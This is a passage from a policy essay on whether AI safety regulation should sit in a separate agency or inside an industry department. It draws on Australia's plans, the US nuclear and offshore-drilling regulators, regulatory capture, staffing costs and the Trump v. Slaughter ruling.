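The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, complained through its chief executive, Prins Ralson, that the plan said nothing about the people who would carry it out. The society wants the government to set clear skill requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. Although it has an obvious interest in professional standards for its members, its objection is sound. Even evaluators with full access to a model need enough skill to defend their findings against the developer's engineers.

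Creating a second body could make the shortage worse. The regulator will need people who can tell whether a company's safety framework is any good, and the institute will need similar people to run the tests. Both will compete with AI companies for these people. The committee recommended more money for the institute, but the November announcement gave no budget for either body.

Sharing the institute's experts would be cheaper than hiring two teams, but it would leave the regulator dependent on staff in the industry department, whose minister wants AI companies to invest in Australia. The government hopes more of them will train models there, partly because it expects this to give officials more "access and influence". OpenAI is already involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. A regulator with its own head could still penalise a developer against the industry minister's wishes,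 but it would struggle if the institute had not tested its model properly.

### Control of the commissioner, the institute and the regulator

| Question | Canada's proposed commissioner | Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australia's planned regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The minister would have chosen a departmental official, with no fixed term | The industry department | Undecided |
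| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through the department | Taxpayers, through the department | Undecided |
| Can it make binding rules? | No; the cabinet and the minister would have made them | No | Undecided |
| Can it punish? | Only under a scheme of fines that the cabinet had yet to write; courts would have tried offences | No | Yes, but the procedure and amounts are undecided |
| Who can overrule it? | The minister, and the Federal Court | The department and its minister | Courts and Parliament; a minister's role is undecided |

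Australia already has a specialised technology regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. It created the office in 2015 to deal with online harm, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The government has not said whether the AI regulator will follow that model. The bill will have to specify who can dismiss the AI regulator's head and whether a minister can direct its investigations. Without limits on these powers, the regulator could be as easy for a minister to control as Canada's commissioner would have been.

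## Arguments for and against a separate AI regulator

Australia's plan for a separate regulator resembles proposals legal scholars made for the United States a decade ago. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed that Congress create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would have been optional, but developers of uncertified systems would have been strictly liable for harm, meaning victims would not have had to prove carelessness. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a stronger agency that would have sorted algorithms by complexity and danger, set standards for them, and kept the most dangerous off the market until it approved them.

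Scherer and Tutt both wanted specialists who could act before a product hurt anyone, because courts mostly hear about products after they have caused harm. That is a good reason to give some agency power over AI, but an existing department could hold that power. Whether the agency should be separate depends more on how officials behave when they have several responsibilities and on who can put pressure on them.

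### Departments with many goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, used economic theory to explain why government agencies neglect some of their goals. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Legislators and ministers reward officials for results they can measure.
2. Some goals conflict, so work on one makes another harder to achieve.
3. Officials therefore do too little for a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure.
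4. In a department that promotes industry, the safety of frontier AI is that kind of goal.
5. Safety should therefore go to a body that does not promote industry.

Suppose an industry department has ten AI specialists helping companies build data centres, and it moves five of them to testing models for biological dangers. The minister will have fewer data centres to count, and the best possible result of the tests is that nothing happens. The department could therefore neglect the tests even if its officials are neither lazy nor too friendly with the industry. Biber expects the same distortion even in an agency whose staff share the legislature's aims.

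The fourth step applies to the US Commerce Department and the industry departments in Canada and Australia. It applies less well to California's Office of Emergency Services, because reading AI incident reports takes time away from responding to wildfires but does not make them harder to fight.

A separate regulator would still have conflicting goals. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to keep unsafe medicines off the market and also approve good ones quickly. An AI regulator would face the same tension whenever a test delayed a launch, and legislators might also tell it to protect trade secrets or help small companies.

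Biber also warns that splitting an agency is often impractical, and describes ways to make a second agency watch the first. The second agency can act as a "lobbyist", which comments on decisions but cannot stop them, or as a "regulator", which can block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to the regulator role when it reviews other agencies' projects for harm to endangered species. Blocking powers work better than comments but lead to more lawsuits. Under this model, an industry department could keep its AI work, and a small safety office would have the right to object to its decisions.

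The evidence on how well multi-purpose regulators perform is mixed. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* compared many US agencies and found that those combining regulation with other important work generally did worse than those that only regulated or hardly regulated. But it also found that combining conflicting goals could be better than dividing them between agencies, because the tasks behind them may need close coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with a formal model.

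Staff can also become unsure what their work is for. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* found more of this uncertainty in agencies whose staff had to both support and restrain the same people. It also warned that separating the missions could cause coordination failures.

Coordination matters a good deal for frontier AI because the people who help a developer fix a dangerous model need much the same access and skills as those who decide whether the developer broke the law. If they work for different bodies, the regulator may have to wait for evidence that another body already has. The argument from neglected goals therefore supports separating safety from industrial promotion more strongly than it supports moving every safety task to a new body.

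### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power is the best-known example of separating promotion from safety. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. During the 1960s, critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design and plant location were too weak. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the AEC and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate safety and another agency for energy research.

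The split shows that a conflict of roles can damage a regulator's reputation so badly that even the industry's supporters want it abolished, but not that a new agency will behave differently. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC, including among senior staff. They thought the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that its inspectors often failed to check things for themselves.

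They also doubted that five commissioners could manage an emergency together and recommended a single administrator. The same problem arises in designing an AI regulator that can shut down a model. A commission is harder for one person to misuse, but the model may keep running while the members discuss the order.

This doesn't prove that the split was a mistake. The AEC might have handled the accident worse, and four years is a short time to change how people work. But the NRC inherited its regulatory staff from the AEC, along with some of their old habits. An AI regulator that took its first staff from an industry department could have the same problem.

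### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. Within about a month, the department announced that it would split the MMS into three because, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said, the agency had "conflicting missions".

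Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* showed that Congress had largely stopped asking about drilling safety, so any neglect of safety at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) may not be explained solely by the agency's profits from drilling. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 congressional hearings with testimony from MMS staff dealt with the regulation of offshore drilling, but only one did between 1996 and 2009. Public opinion had also changed. In 1990, Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. A separate safety agency would have had to answer to the same Congress and voters.

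Carrigan also found that the break-up did little to change how the staff worked together, and he considered it largely symbolic. In the same period, the Interior Department tightened its safety rules, including its standards for blowout preventers, and increased inspections, so it would be hard to credit the break-up with any later improvement.

On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior put leasing and safety back together in one bureau. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cited duplicated management and computer systems, and argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the way the MMS was organised. This is a weak defence, because a safety regulator exists to catch such failures. The department evidently still saw some danger in combining roles, since it kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of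 interest.

Critics expect the merger of the Interior Department's offshore energy agencies to weaken safety. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC pointed to the conflict between leasing and safety. The merger order gives critics some reason for concern, because it also promises to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It is too early to tell whether they are right.

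The two splits also differed in who made them. Congress created the NRC, which survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). An Interior Secretary created the offshore bureaus, and a later Secretary merged them with a four-page order. A later minister could undo an AI safety office created by ministerial order just as easily.

### Would a single-industry regulator be easier to capture?

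The risk that an industry will capture its regulator is an argument against a separate AI regulator as well as for one. Officials who deal with one industry hear mostly from that industry, and many will have worked for it or hope to. A broad department deals with several industries that want different things, so it should be harder for one of them to dominate.

The danger seems particularly great for frontier AI because it has so few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier rules to concern only 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. A regulator would get to know them very well, depend on them for much of its information, and have few other companies to compare them with.

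But AI companies can also win over a broad department, particularly if its minister wants them to build data centres. The US Minerals Management Service belonged to a large department with many other responsibilities, but it became a prominent example of alleged capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that the fossil fuel industry had long exploited the agency's weakness.

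The agency's most embarrassing scandal is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Carrigan notes, the employees involved worked in a programme that collected payments from oil companies, not in safety regulation. Investigators found that nine employees had accepted gifts from the industry, such as trips and event tickets, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

A regulator can be lenient without being captured by the companies it oversees. *Captured by Disaster?* quotes Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition of capture, which requires that regulation benefit the companies instead of the public. If Congress and voters wanted more drilling, a lenient Minerals Management Service (MMS) may partly have been doing what they asked. Similarly, an AI regulator might go easy on developers because the government wants to stay ahead of China, and moving the regulator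 out of its department would not change that goal.

Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) looks beyond the usual question of who can fire an agency's head. It also considers where the agency gets its money, whether its officials can later work for the industry, whether it has conflicting jobs, and whether it can publish information that helps the public put pressure on it. Legislators could write safeguards on most of these points for an office inside an existing department too. Because there are so few AI developers, a ban on taking a job with one of them soon after leaving government might do more good than creating a separate agency, though it could also deter experts who cannot easily find similar work elsewhere.

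### Expertise and public pay

Supporters of a new body hope a clear mission will attract people who would not join a large department. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) suggested that building a specialised institution might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than changing an existing one, especially if the work was specialised and likely to grow. Her paper compared several designs for a European AI agency, including one that would coordinate other bodies and one that would investigate, but did not recommend any of them. She thought it quite possible that the EU would create an agency within ten years, but the EU put its AI Office inside the Commission instead.

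A separate AI regulator would draw on the same limited supply of experts as existing departments. If it hires the only three people in government who can test a model for biological risks, the departments they leave will understand AI less well.

Pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring than mission, but Congress can allow higher pay whether or not the regulator is separate. It lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, a separate agency, pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and it gives similar freedom to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is part of the Treasury. Congress could give an AI office in the Commerce Department the same exemption, but the office still could not match what leading AI companies offer. It would probably have to rely on people who care about the work, want a few years of government experience, or can share their time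 with a university.

### How long a new body takes to start

Opponents of a new agency often argue that AI is developing too fast to wait for one. Experience suggests that the time needed to set up an agency varies widely.

| Body | Decision to create it | Start | Staff it could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Law signed 11 October 1974 | Opened 19 January 1975, after 100 days | The AEC's regulatory staff |
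| Two offshore bureaus | Break-up of the MMS announced in May 2010 | Separated in October 2011, after about 17 months | MMS staff |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Law signed in July 2010 | Opened in July 2011, after a year | Staff from several financial regulators |
| New York's AI office | Amendments signed 27 March 2026 | First full-time employee appointed 21 September 2026, after almost six months | Financial regulator's staff |

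The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened fastest even though it was a separate agency, because Congress moved an existing workforce into it. New York's office inside its financial regulator took longer, although it could borrow the regulator's staff. A new AI regulator could start quickly if it took over an existing team, such as the US government's AI testing centre, but it would be slow to start if it had to recruit everyone, whether it was a separate agency or part of an existing department.

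A new regulator can be expensive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had an operating budget of more than $350 million just over a year after its creation, according to Carrigan. But the CFPB took over consumer protection from several agencies and had to oversee an entire financial industry. A frontier AI regulator would oversee only a few companies, though testing their models could require expensive computing power.

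The CFPB is also an example of a partly separate regulator. It is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the President appoints its director, and the Reserve's board cannot review its rules or budget. Its money comes from the Reserve's income, so Congress does not have to vote on it every year. A legislature could similarly put an AI regulator inside an existing department to share buildings, lawyers and payroll staff, but bar the department's head from interfering in its cases.

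A government that hurries to create a regulator may regret the design later. Stix warned that new institutions are hard to change and can limit what governments can do later. She added that deciding not to create one also has lasting effects. A temporary arrangement in an industry department may become permanent because people get used to it.

### Overlap with other regulators

Tutt wanted one national agency partly because he doubted that many separate regulators could keep up with algorithms. If the medicines, aviation and financial regulators each write their own tests, they may duplicate work and contradict one another. The dangers of general-purpose models may also fall outside every regulator's responsibilities, as Greg Sadler argued about Australia.

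One objection to a separate AI regulator is that AI can fail in completely different ways in a hospital and in a bank, and AI specialists may know little about either setting. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues raised similar practical doubts in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that proposals often did not fit the harm they were supposed to prevent. They also thought reforms unrelated to AI would better address some of the worries behind AI regulation. A new agency responsible for all AI could spend years on problems that another regulator already understands.

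These doubts count much more against a general AI regulator than against one for frontier models. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool while a frontier regulator checks the security of the underlying model's weights, and neither needs the other's expertise. The EU divides the work roughly this way. There will still be disputes over which regulator is responsible, for example when a hospital's AI system fails because of a fault in the underlying model.

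A coordinator can help with such disputes, as Ireland's new office is meant to. Stix cautioned that coordinators are less neutral than they appear. They tend to favour whatever position most of their members share, and the members with the most resources have the most influence over that position. A small AI office that tried to coordinate a central bank and a data-protection authority might mostly follow them.

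### Trump v. Slaughter and political control

Independence from politicians used to be one of the main advantages of a separate federal agency. The Supreme Court removed much of that independence in *Trump v. Slaughter*, its June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who cannot control that power without being able to dismiss the people who use it. The majority also found support in the debates of the first Congress, which created the first executive departments in 1789.

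Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not specifically mention removal and that early judges and politicians disagreed about it. She also attacked the exception for the Federal Reserve, which kept its protection from removal by a 5–4 vote in *Trump v. Cook*, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026). If the President must always control executive power, it is hard to see why setting interest rates should be an exception. A new AI regulator could not rely on the distinct history that preserved the Federal Reserve's protection.

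A reasonable argument for presidential control is that an official who could order a company to switch off its main product would have enormous power, and voters could not remove that official directly. If the President could dismiss the official, voters would at least know whom to blame. But the same control would let a president drop a case against a friendly developer or start one against a critic, so the argument is stronger for broad policy than for individual investigations.

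Congress still has a few ways to protect a federal AI body from presidential control, such as giving it no power over companies. According to the National Law Review, the majority preserved the old rule for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An institute that tested models with developers' consent and published the results might qualify, but one that could compel a developer to hand over a model probably would not. The Supreme Court also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, so an AI testing office could advise legislators without answering to the President, though another body would have to act on its findings.

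Congress could also make it harder for a regulator to act without support from both parties. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the President's party, and needs four votes to restrict a model. At least one member of the other party would have to agree. But after *Slaughter* the President could dismiss both opposition members, leaving too few votes to restrict any model. The rule would stop a president from using the commission against a company without the other party's support, but it would also let a president who wanted no enforcement prevent it through dismissals.

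Legislators should also assume they will have trouble taking power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given some agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. He expected a president to veto any attempt to reduce those powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. If Congress lets an AI regulator block training runs because it trusts the current president, the next president will have that power too.

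A separate federal regulator could have a single mission, its own staff, and duties that no department secretary could reassign. Congress could require it to publish its test results and explain its decisions, which would make it harder for a president to interfere unnoticed.
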